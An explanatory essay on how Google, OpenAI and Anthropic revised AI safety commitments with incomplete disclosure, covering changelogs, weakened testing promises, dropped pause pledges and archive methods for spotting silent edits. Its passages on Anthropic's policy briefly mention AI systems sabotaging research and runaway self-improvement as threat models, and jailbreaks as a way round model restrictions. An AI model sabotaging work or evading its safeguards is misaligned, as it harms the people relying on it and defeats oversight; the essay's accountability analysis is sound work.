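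OpenAI changed the mission statement on its Form 990, a tax return that few people read. On the 2023 form, OpenAI said it aimed to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On the 2024 form, its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim described the difference in The Conversation about three months after the 2024 form's release in November 2025.

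The deletion of "safely" attracted the most attention, but OpenAI also removed the clause about financial return, which was arguably more concrete. The company had restructured in October 2025, turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, in which investors hold ordinary shares. After that, it would have been hard for OpenAI to keep describing itself as unconstrained by a need for returns.

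The new wording had already appeared in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles it published in 2018, which gave the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI may simply have replaced the tax form's version with the one it used everywhere else. That would explain the loss of "safely" without any decision to care less about safety, and the Charter also says that OpenAI will try to build "safe and beneficial" systems. OpenAI does not appear to have explained the change on the form.

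The wording still has some legal weight, because Delaware's attorney general required, as a condition of the restructuring, that directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. That condition protects safety more firmly than the word "safely" on a tax form did. But the mission statement no longer mentions safety, so the directors have to infer from "benefits all of humanity" how much risk is acceptable.

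### OpenAI's promise to show its governing documents

Organisations also report on Form 990 whether the public can see their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements. From its founding, OpenAI had reported that anyone could review all three. When WIRED asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI replied that its policy had changed and supplied only a financial statement that left out most of its operations.

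WIRED published its account in January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that its practice had changed only after someone asked. Niko Felix, the spokesperson who had explained the edit to the military ban that same month, said that OpenAI followed industry standards, and that since 2022 this had meant not distributing additional internal documents. By OpenAI's account, the offer had lapsed about a year or more before a journalist tried to take it up.

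OpenAI probably had no legal duty to release its current bylaws or conflict-of-interest rules. US tax law requires charities to show people their returns and their application for tax exemption, but not those documents. Readers had good reason to rely on OpenAI's answer on the form, because it repeated that answer year after year while presenting itself as a more open alternative to companies like Google. But "promise" may be too strong a word for the answer, since the form covers what an organisation does in a given year.

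After this change, people could no longer obtain OpenAI's bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy. WIRED requested them a month after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then, under pressure from staff and investors, reinstated him. The bylaws would have helped outsiders understand the board's power over its chief executive, and the conflict-of-interest policy would have shown what rules applied to Altman's investments in other companies.

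## When is a change only partly announced?

OpenAI did not announce its new mission statement or the end of its offer to show people its governing documents. A company can also announce a revision without disclosing everything it weakened. Google did this with its AI Principles on 4 February 2025, and OpenAI did it ten weeks later with its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's case is subtler because it published a changelog of twelve items, several of them unflattering.

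### The list Google removed

Google wrote its AI Principles in 2018 after a staff revolt over Project Maven, a US defence programme that used AI to identify military targets (Bicheno, 2025). The company did not renew its Maven contract and promised not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems, according to *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), a post by the privacy group EPIC. Google made the promise in a four-item section headed "AI applications we will not pursue" and deleted the whole section in February 2025.

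A letter published by Senator Markey's office (2025) quotes all four entries and parts of the new text. The table shows each entry beside the closest wording in the new principles or in the post that introduced them.

| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Closest wording in February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause "overall harm" | Google will assess whether "the benefits substantially outweigh potential risks" |
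| Weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people | None |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | None specific to surveillance |
| Technologies whose purpose conflicts with international law and human rights | Google will use oversight and due diligence to "align with" international law and human rights |

The fourth entry remains as an aim, and it may still rule out some of the surveillance that the third entry covered. Nothing replaced the entry on weapons. That entry was narrower than headlines about a weapons ban suggested, since it covered only technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to hurt people. Google could have sold logistics software to an army without breaking it.

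Within that narrow scope, though, the old rule barred Google from building a weapon however large the benefits. Under the new approach, Google weighs benefits against risks case by case, so it could approve a weapon. Outsiders could also apply the old rule themselves by asking whether a product was a weapon, but they can't see how Google weighs a project's benefits against its risks.

### The reasons Google gave

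James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, introduced the new principles in a post whose title refers to Google's annual report on responsible AI. The principles come third in the post, after that report and a new version of the Frontier Safety Framework.

Manyika and Hassabis gave several reasons for the update. AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people use. Bodies such as the G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had since published frameworks that companies could share. There was also a global competition for leadership in AI. Google thought democracies should win it, and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

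Google gave these as reasons for revising its 2018 principles, but not for dropping the limit on weapons, which the post never mentions. The last reason could explain that change too. If Google had come to think that democracies needed its help with defence, its own ban on weapons would have been an obstacle. But only a reader who remembered the old list could work that out. The senators thought Google came closest to mentioning the deletion when it promised to "pursue AI responsibly". The remark about national security comes closer, though readers still couldn't learn from it that Google had removed a pledge.

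### How reporters found the deletion

Reporters noticed the change within hours. Bloomberg relied on screenshots of the old page (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). TechCrunch credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first, and *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) had quoted that passage by 00:16 UTC on 5 February, still the afternoon of 4 February in California. In the Washington Post, *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) used a copy from the Internet Archive, a public library of old web pages, to show that the list had still been up on 30 January.

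When Bloomberg and the news agency AFP asked Google about the change, a spokesperson referred each of them to the post instead of confirming that the pledge was gone. The post "made no mention of the promises", as AFP noted in Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* (2025).

Google did not mention the deletion, but by the next day outlets as small as the Jersey Evening Post (2025) had reported it. AFP also gave context that Google had not. Its report, which Fortune ran as *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025), noted that the new principles appeared just weeks after Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, attended President Trump's inauguration.

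Three Democratic senators, Edward Markey, Jeff Merkley and Peter Welch, wrote to Pichai on 19 February. They complained that the post "made no reference to the removal of these long-standing commitments" and that the new language was too vague to show which technologies Google would refuse to build. They first asked why Google had removed the limits on weapons and surveillance, which the post had not explained. They also asked whether Google was now developing anything that could be considered a weapon, and whether it would consult its workers before starting projects that conflicted with the 2018 principles. Citing a WIRED report, they said the change had worried current and former employees. That reaction was much milder than the 2018 revolt, although employees had less to react to in 2025, when they were responding to the loss of a rule rather than to a particular contract.

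### OpenAI's twelve-item changelog

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes how the company tests its models for abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI published a beta version in December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025. Version 2 has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing risks, for example by helping novices make known biological weapons, and "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI says it will not release a High model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk.

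OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) ends its main text with a changelog, Appendix A. The table compares some of the changes from the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to version 2 with the changelog's account of them.

| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | One of four tracked risks | Outside the framework | Item 4 states this |
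| Safety drills | At least yearly, as a recommended minimum | No provision | Item 10 says OpenAI will "deprioritize" them |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, under conditions | Item 11 mentions the subject |
| Tests on fine-tuned models | A general promise | An example, for models whose weights OpenAI will release | Item 6 promises "more detail" on testing |
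| Models derived from one below High | No exemption | Ordinarily no additional safety measures | No entry |
| Outside audits | Independent third parties "will" audit the evaluations | Third-party testing if OpenAI deems it warranted and feasible | No entry |
| Retesting during training | Includes every time effective computing power more than doubles | No numerical trigger | No entry |

OpenAI included unflattering changes in the changelog as well as improvements. It wrote plainly that it was dropping persuasion from the framework and giving up on safety drills.

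Item 11 does not plainly announce the change concerning rivals, although Zhu cites it when counting that change as an announced weakening. The item mentions only "maintaining responsible safeguards and reinforcing responsible practices across the industry" if another company releases a dangerous system. Someone who read only that line would probably not guess that OpenAI's own safeguards could become weaker. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), says plainly that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements", so the two documents together do announce the change.

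To lower its safeguards under this clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has released such a system, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI also promised to "publicly acknowledge" the adjustment, but it made no similar promise about future edits to the framework.

### Tests on fine-tuned models

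Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a narrower set of material. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon might fine-tune a general model on virology, and it could then perform better at the task than the model OpenAI had tested. OpenAI promised in the beta to account for this by running its evaluations on base models and "also on fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards in place, to measure the worst known case.

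Version 2 still aims to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model. It calls for the strongest settings, the best available supporting software and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. But fine-tuning, which anyone with a model's weights can do, now appears only in brackets, as an example of how testers might adapt their methods to the access outsiders will have: "e.g. doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

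The new approach is defensible because an ordinary attacker can't fine-tune a model that OpenAI keeps on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune. Version 2 also requires OpenAI to reassess a model it later opens to fine-tuning, if that change makes the old assessment out of date. But someone who stole the weights could fine-tune them, and a test without fine-tuning would underestimate what the stolen model could do.

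Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, noticed the change at once and wrote on X that "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). He conceded that people could disagree about whether the tests were necessary, and was "overall happy" that OpenAI had updated the framework, which no law required it to do.

The word "quietly" is fair here. In item 6 of the changelog, which covers this part of the framework, OpenAI says it is providing more detail and "will consider a range of techniques". It doesn't say that one technique has changed from a promise to an example, and it doesn't mention fine-tuned tests in the announcement.

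OpenAI may never have run these tests routinely. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, written while the promise still stood, Adler praised it and noted that no other company had promised as much, but found little evidence in OpenAI's public reports that it was following through. Zach Stein-Perlman said in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had ignored the part about fine-tuning. If so, the revision changed OpenAI's written policy more than its practice. A changelog entry would also have prompted people to ask whether OpenAI had kept the promise while it lasted.

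OpenAI did such testing in the one case that version 2 still names. Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b, it fine-tuned the model for malicious use to see whether the model could reach the High threshold. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. The experiments covered cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons, but not AI self-improvement, the framework's third tracked category.

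### Footnote 6

Adler's complaint was about how OpenAI tests a model. Footnote 6 of version 2 covers new models that OpenAI makes from one it has already tested. OpenAI can fine-tune the original, distil it (train a smaller model to imitate it) or quantise it (store its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run). If the original was below the High threshold, the footnote says the new models "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe that their capability has risen significantly.

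The beta has no such exemption. It doesn't specifically mention distilled or quantised models, but it commits OpenAI to running evaluations as often as necessary to catch "any non-trivial capability change". Version 2 calls for testing these models only if OpenAI has some reason to suspect a significant change. The most reliable way to detect one would be to run the tests that the footnote makes less likely.

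This is a small concession for quantised and distilled models, because compression seldom makes a model more capable and a distilled model is usually weaker than the one it imitates. Retesting every compressed copy would take up time that OpenAI's safety staff could spend on new models. Fine-tuning is different, because people do it to make a model better at something. OpenAI acknowledged in the beta that fine-tuning "may better elicit model capabilities along a particular risk category". The footnote's practical effect depends on how readily OpenAI suspects that a fine-tuned model has improved in a dangerous area, and it hasn't published a rule for that.

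Neither the changelog nor the announcement mentions the footnote. Zhu counts it among the ten material changes, out of 42 in this revision, that OpenAI's account does not identify even in general terms.

### What other critics noticed

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who comments on AI policy, warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*: "Do not rely on Appendix A as a changelog. It is incomplete." Mowshowitz reviewed the new framework section by section but did not discuss footnote 6, and objected most strongly to the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI had announced. Mowshowitz also regretted the loss of "unknown unknowns", the beta's provision for dangers that nobody had yet identified. The changelog does not mention this removal. Stein-Perlman welcomed it, arguing that the provision had never made sense and that OpenAI had ignored it.

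The critics also disagreed about fine-tuning. Mowshowitz liked the reasoning behind the change that worried Adler, which was that tests should match the conditions real attackers would face. But Mowshowitz added that the results of such a test apply only to those conditions, so OpenAI should state its assumptions, for instance that users cannot fine-tune the model, and test again if those assumptions stop being true.

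Stein-Perlman picked out the change to outside audits. In the beta, OpenAI said that independent third parties would audit its evaluations by reproducing the results or reviewing the methods. In version 2, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants third-party testing. Stein-Perlman called the new wording "weaker but more honest" because OpenAI had not kept the old commitment. That is a reasonable defence of the edit, but it doesn't justify leaving the edit out of the changelog.

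OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly to Adler or Mowshowitz on any of these points.

### Why a partial changelog can mislead more than none

Selective omission occurs when a company reports some of its changes and leaves out others. The term applies whether the company left them out because they seemed unimportant, because they were embarrassing, or by accident.

Readers who find no changelog know they have to compare the two versions to learn what changed, but a list of twelve numbered items gives them some reason to think that someone at the company has already done so. Commitments missing from the list then appear unchanged. Unflattering items strengthen that impression, because a company that admits to abandoning safety drills seems unlikely to omit a change to a footnote.

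Suppose, for illustration, that a company weakens 30% of the commitments in a policy. Without a changelog, a reader should give any one commitment a 30% chance of having been weakened. Now suppose the company publishes a changelog that lists half of the weakened commitments. Of all the commitments, 15% are weakened but unlisted and 70% are intact, so the chance that an unlisted commitment has been weakened is 15/85, or about 18%. The list is useful to a reader who knows it is only half complete. But a reader who believes it includes 90% of the weakened commitments will put the chance at 3/73, or about 4%, which is too low by a factor of more than four. That reader would have been better calibrated with no changelog at all.

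A partial account also affects which changes people discuss. Goldman and Kahn gave most of their article on version 2 to persuasion and the clause about rivals, both of which OpenAI had announced. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, told them that nothing the company says about AI safety is "carved in stone". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Another researcher, who spoke anonymously, defended the decision on persuasion, partly because the risk is hard to test for before release. Adler's point about fine-tuned models got one paragraph. Footnote 6 got none and went largely unexamined, although it is arguably harder to defend than the announced changes where fine-tuned models are concerned.

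Announcing only part of a change doesn't always work in a company's favour. The removal of Google's list was easy to spot because the list had been a famous part of the principles. People are much less likely to notice an obscure weakening in a document that few of them know well.

### Changes too minor to list

The innocent explanation is that people who write changelogs leave out what they consider minor. OpenAI had rewritten and reorganised the whole framework, so a complete list would have been long, with many entries of little interest. It introduced its twelve items with "Key changes include", so it did not claim that the list was complete. Its staff could easily have seen footnote 6 as a practical note about which models to test rather than the loss of a safeguard. The footnote is hedged with "in general" and "ordinarily", and it replaced no explicit rule in the beta.

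This explanation is weaker for the fine-tuning promise. OpenAI had stated the promise in two places in the beta, no other company had made a similar one, and the changelog has an item on the same subject. The beta also required any team that wanted to change the framework to submit the proposed new text with a summary of the evidence for and against it. If OpenAI followed that procedure, someone had already written down the case for narrowing the promise, and adding a sentence to the changelog would have taken little extra work.

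Google's pledge on weapons was clearly important enough to mention, since the company had made it in response to one of the best-known protests in its history. Google left it out of the post on the morning of 4 February, then sent the same post to reporters who had asked specifically about the deletion. If the post was meant only to present the new principles, as the company might say, that would explain the original omission but not why Google sent the post in reply to the reporters' questions. A year later Google (2026) wrote that it had updated the principles "to reflect our latest understanding of the opportunities and risks" of AI.

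## What did Anthropic say when it dropped its pause commitment?

Google and OpenAI each announced a policy revision without disclosing everything it removed. Anthropic came much closer to full disclosure in February 2026, when it gave up the central promise of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It explained its reasons in a long post and described the old promise in the new policy's introduction, and two of its senior people publicly discussed the change. But the post never mentions pausing, which was part of the old promise.

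### The old commitment

Anthropic first published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. Version 2.0 (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The policy set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological weapon. A model that crossed a threshold needed stricter protections, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When version 2.0 came out, all of Anthropic's models were at ASL-2. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

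Version 2.0 also set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 protections that were not ready:

1. It could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's responses.
2. If those fell short, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete its weights if the problem was security.
3. It would not train any model of equal or greater capability. If a model in training reached that level, Anthropic would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

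Anthropic had promised to pause training only if it could not protect the model from theft, so it could go on training a model it did not yet know how to release safely.

The policy also had an exception, which Anthropic widened in 2024. Under the 2023 text, Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. A footnote in the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its requirements if any other developer was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. This meant an ordinary commercial rival could trigger the exception. The changelog for version 2.0 does not mention the change. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, by Zach Stein-Perlman, quotes both versions of the exception.

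### What replaced it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own plans include keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it will grade itself on. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their risks. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

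Part of the old commitment remains in an appendix about competitors. The table summarises that part from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
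| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' safety measures, delaying as needed |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

"Highly capable" here means only models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model that made it much easier to design a new biological weapon would not qualify unless it also met one of those criteria.

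The appendix also does not require a delay in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, the situation Anthropic cites as its reason for the change. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, but it does not commit to pausing.

### What Anthropic acknowledged, and where

In its post, Anthropic reviewed the policy's original aims and said which had failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence turned out to be too ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models appear before such studies finish.

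Anthropic also thought that one company might be unable to provide the protections later levels would require. It cited a report by RAND, a research organisation, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to be easy to satisfy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

Not all of this is a reason to drop the pause. Ambiguous tests explain why Anthropic failed to persuade others, but the old policy already told it what to do about ambiguity, which was to assume that the model had crossed the threshold. The argument that bears on pausing is the one about acting alone, and Anthropic made it more plainly in the policy's introduction. There it acknowledged that the previous version had committed it to reducing the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers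 did. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore not invoking its old exception for reckless rivals. It removed the commitment before it thought it needed to. (These quotations come from version 3.4, but no later changelog entry mentions a change to the passage, so it probably dates from February.)

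Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter in an interview with TIME. According to Futurism, he said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The post had stressed protections that Anthropic might be unable to provide, whereas Kaplan was talking about stopping training, which Anthropic could do and had promised to do, but no longer considered worthwhile.

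Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, published a personal account the same day. Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and held Anthropic responsible for giving people the impression that it had bound itself to pause. Karnofsky also wrote that the old rules created pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, a problem the official post left out. The people testing a model have a reason to conclude that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it means the company must stop work.

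Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had written on its version history page that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, a capability that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage. Such a subjective test would have been easy to influence, though the entry doesn't show that such pressure affected the result.

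Karnofsky also wrote that the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. That is true of the 2024 footnote but a generous reading of the 2023 text about rogue states and imminent catastrophe.

Anthropic disclosed much less about the smaller changes than about the end of its pause commitment. Its changelog entry for version 3.0 describes "a comprehensive rewrite" and links to the post. Its website lists no redline for that version, though it has one for version 2.2 and for every version since 3.0. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company to notifying the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protections. It also had thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons, and listed hacking as an ability that might need stronger safeguards. Version 3.4 contains none of these,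 and the post does not mention removing any of them. Anthropic may deal with some of them in other documents, such as the Frontier Compliance Framework it publishes to meet legal requirements.

### Objections

Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy during its dispute with the Pentagon, three days before the talks collapsed. The dispute was about whether the Pentagon could use Claude for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while the policy mainly governs how Anthropic develops and releases its models. That difference and Karnofsky's year of advocacy make it unlikely that Anthropic was hurriedly loosening its rules under pressure, despite the suspicious timing.

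Heidy Khlaaf, who had criticised OpenAI's edit to its military ban, objected to the announcement itself, calling it strategic and a sign that Anthropic was open for business. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. Khlaaf thought the policy had been flawed from the start because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected harms from existing products, such as ordinary chatbot errors. Khlaaf's view of the motive is hard to test, because a company that sincerely wanted to explain itself could publish the same post as one that wanted to reassure investors.

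Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company faces consequences for walking back its promises, even if they were never hard commitments and it has a strong reason. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, was more favourable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, judging it better to be honest about constraints than to keep "commitments that won't be followed ...". But it worried that other companies would use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It also noted that the new roadmap and Risk Reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

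These critics could argue about whether Anthropic was right without first having to establish what it had done, as reporters had to when Google removed its weapons pledge. Anthropic's openness also led readers of version 3.0 to tell the company that two passages were unclear, and it revised them within six weeks. One passage concerned pausing, and Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it.

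The announcement left open whether Anthropic would ever pause. The appendix depends on terms such as "significant lead" and "strong evidence", and Anthropic decides when they apply. The policy requires external review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted it so heavily that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company accountable, can now request a review at other times. Outsiders also can't check Kaplan's claim that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone.

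### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic had revised the policy before. In October 2024 it volunteered that it had broken some of its own rules, for example by finishing one round of tests three days late. It then extended the interval between comprehensive tests from three months to six, and wrote in the changelog that the shorter interval had forced its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Stein-Perlman noted that the new rule was weaker but thought six months was acceptable for now.

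In 2023 Anthropic promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". When it launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that the policy still did not define ASL-4. Lovely also reported that the version history page did not flag the removal of the promise.

A spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. This was at best a partial answer, because the October 2024 version still promised to add the capability thresholds for ASL-4. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did define those thresholds. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests of whether a model was approaching a threshold, and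 that the current policy did not include them.

Anthropic had in fact dropped the promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, and had recorded this in the changelog at the end of that document. It wrote that it would no longer commit to defining the tests for each safety level before its models reached the level below. It explained that capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, and that it would instead reconsider all of them whenever it upgraded its safeguards. A copy of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* stored on 2 April 2025 already includes the entry, so the company did not add it in response to Lovely's article seven weeks later. A reader pointed out the entry in a comment, and the article now says that a PDF linked from the version history page discusses the change.

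The removal was therefore not a silent edit, but it was easy to miss. The version history page describes version 2.1 as "minor updates". It mentions the new commitment to reconsider the thresholds, but not the promise it replaced. The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, because the board must approve each revision in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Lovely believed that any change important enough to involve the trust deserved a clearer flag.

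Anthropic never fully defined ASL-4. In its February 2026 post, it described the higher levels as "largely undefined" and said it had "hoped" to develop them once it knew more. Although this was its most candid announcement, Anthropic did not mention that in 2023 it had committed to defining ASL-4 by a particular point.

### Insiders and the launch of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in version 2.2, eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4 under that standard. The day after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, welcomed the new protections but wrote in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025) that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute so you can meet requirements" was not how safety policies should work.

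Anthropic had promised "robust insider risk controls" against most insiders, and the revision put sophisticated ones outside the standard. It had disclosed the change, so this was not a silent edit. Its published defence is the reasoning in the policy's changelog:

- **Weapons:** The main danger was that large numbers of people would gain access to a model without safeguards. A jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's restrictions, was more likely to cause that than theft, and few employees were capable of stealing a model.
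- **Automated AI research:** The main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not generally depend on anyone stealing it.

The argument about weapons is plausible, but the one about AI research fits less well with the rest of the policy. The policy required ASL-3 security, which is designed to prevent theft, for models that reached the threshold for automating an entry-level researcher's work.

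Neither argument explains the timing. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had known since launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that it might soon need these protections. It may have discovered late that it could not meet the old standard, as Greenblatt suspected, or it may have finished its analysis of the threats that week. The changelog entry is consistent with both. Anthropic could have answered much of Greenblatt's complaint with one sentence on when and why it had reconsidered the standard.

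### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0. The latest version as of mid-November was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Some of the changes made the policy stricter. Version 3.2 gave the trust its power to request external reviews and a say in who conducts them, and version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose where it has redacted a public Risk Report.

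Version 3.4 also reduced access to unredacted Risk Reports inside the company. Anthropic had promised to share them with all staff who had regular clearance, and it now promises to share them with at least 200 employees. It stated both the old rule and the new one, and said some of the information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. Other staff still receive reports with minimal redactions.

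Anthropic's two logs of these revisions, on its website and in the policy itself, don't always match.

| Change | Version history page | Changelog in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1: drops the promise to define the next level's tests | Mentions only the replacement | States the removal and gives a reason |
| 2.2: excludes more insiders from ASL-3 security | States the change and calls it minor | States the change and gives reasons |
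| 3.1: rewords the threshold for automated AI research | A clarification with no significant change of substance | Mostly clarification, but with "some substantive changes" |
| 3.4: revises the same threshold | Says the aim is to "better track the threat model of concern" | Describes a case that will not count as crossing it |

In each of these cases the policy's own changelog is more informative than the web page, which more people probably read. The difference matters most for version 3.4, in which Anthropic decided that progress would not count as dramatically accelerated if its overall pace stayed constant or slowed, even if AI tools made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. This could happen if other sources of progress were running out. Anthropic reasoned that the trend might then simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement.

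That makes this part of the threshold harder to reach, or at least settles an ambiguity in the more permissive direction. It also affects what remains of the pause commitment. In the appendix, Anthropic promises delays only for "highly capable" models, and a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed this threshold. Neither the web page nor the changelog mentions that connection.

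## How do archives and trackers detect an edit?

Anthropic writes both of the logs that record changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy. To check a company's account of a revision, or to find a change it never mentioned, readers need a copy of the old text that the company does not control. Web archives hold most of these as dated copies of pages, known as captures. Reporters used a capture to show that Google's pledge on weapons was still online five days before it disappeared.

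### The procedure

A thorough search for silent edits has seven steps:

1. List the pages to watch, including changelogs and the pages that link to each policy.
2. Capture every page on a schedule.
3. Extract the text, leaving out menus, footers and anything else that appears across the whole site.
4. Run a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the new text with the last stored version.
5. Discard changes of formatting, such as a new heading style or a moved line break.
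6. Judge whether any remaining change is material, meaning that it alters what the company or its customers must or may do.
7. Search everything the company has published for a notice of the change.

Software can do most of the capturing, extracting and comparing, but choosing which pages to track takes more thought. In *Classification of Non-Maintenance Web Content Alterations and Access Reductions to Web Resources*, the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that monitored US government websites, listed ways an organisation can reduce access to online information. One is to "orphan" a page by removing the links that lead to it. The page stays online with the same text, so a diff of it shows no change, but visitors can no longer reach it by browsing the site. A tracker would detect this only if it also monitored the pages that used to contain the links.

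A diff highlights every difference, whether or not it matters. Replacing "will" with "may" changes one word but can turn a duty into an option, while reordering headings may produce pages of highlighted text without changing any rule. Zhu counts a change as material if it alters any of six things: what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what must happen after a given test result. Under the same rules, dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the commitment is guaranteed to cover everything on that list, but dropping an item that follows "for example" is not, because the rule it illustrates still stands.

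These judgements take a lot of staff time when a project watches many pages. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative, a network of academics and non-profits, monitors thousands of US government pages, and its analysts review hundreds of changes a week. Chadha's *Identifying and Prioritizing Important Website Changes* describes a project to rank these changes automatically so that analysts can concentrate on the important ones. AI companies publish far fewer policies, so a small team can read every diff.

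The search for a notice should include old captures of the company's changelog, because the company could have added an entry after someone complained. This check sometimes clears a company of making a silent edit. For example, an archived copy showed that weeks before a journalist asked, Anthropic had recorded the end of its promise to define ASL-4.

### The Wayback Machine and Open Terms Archive

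The Wayback Machine is a public archive of web pages run by the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco. Its collection goes back to 1996. Programs called crawlers follow links across the web and save the pages they reach. Anyone can also use the archive to save a particular page immediately. Each capture has a timestamp, to the second, in Coordinated Universal Time, so its date can be a day ahead of the date in California.

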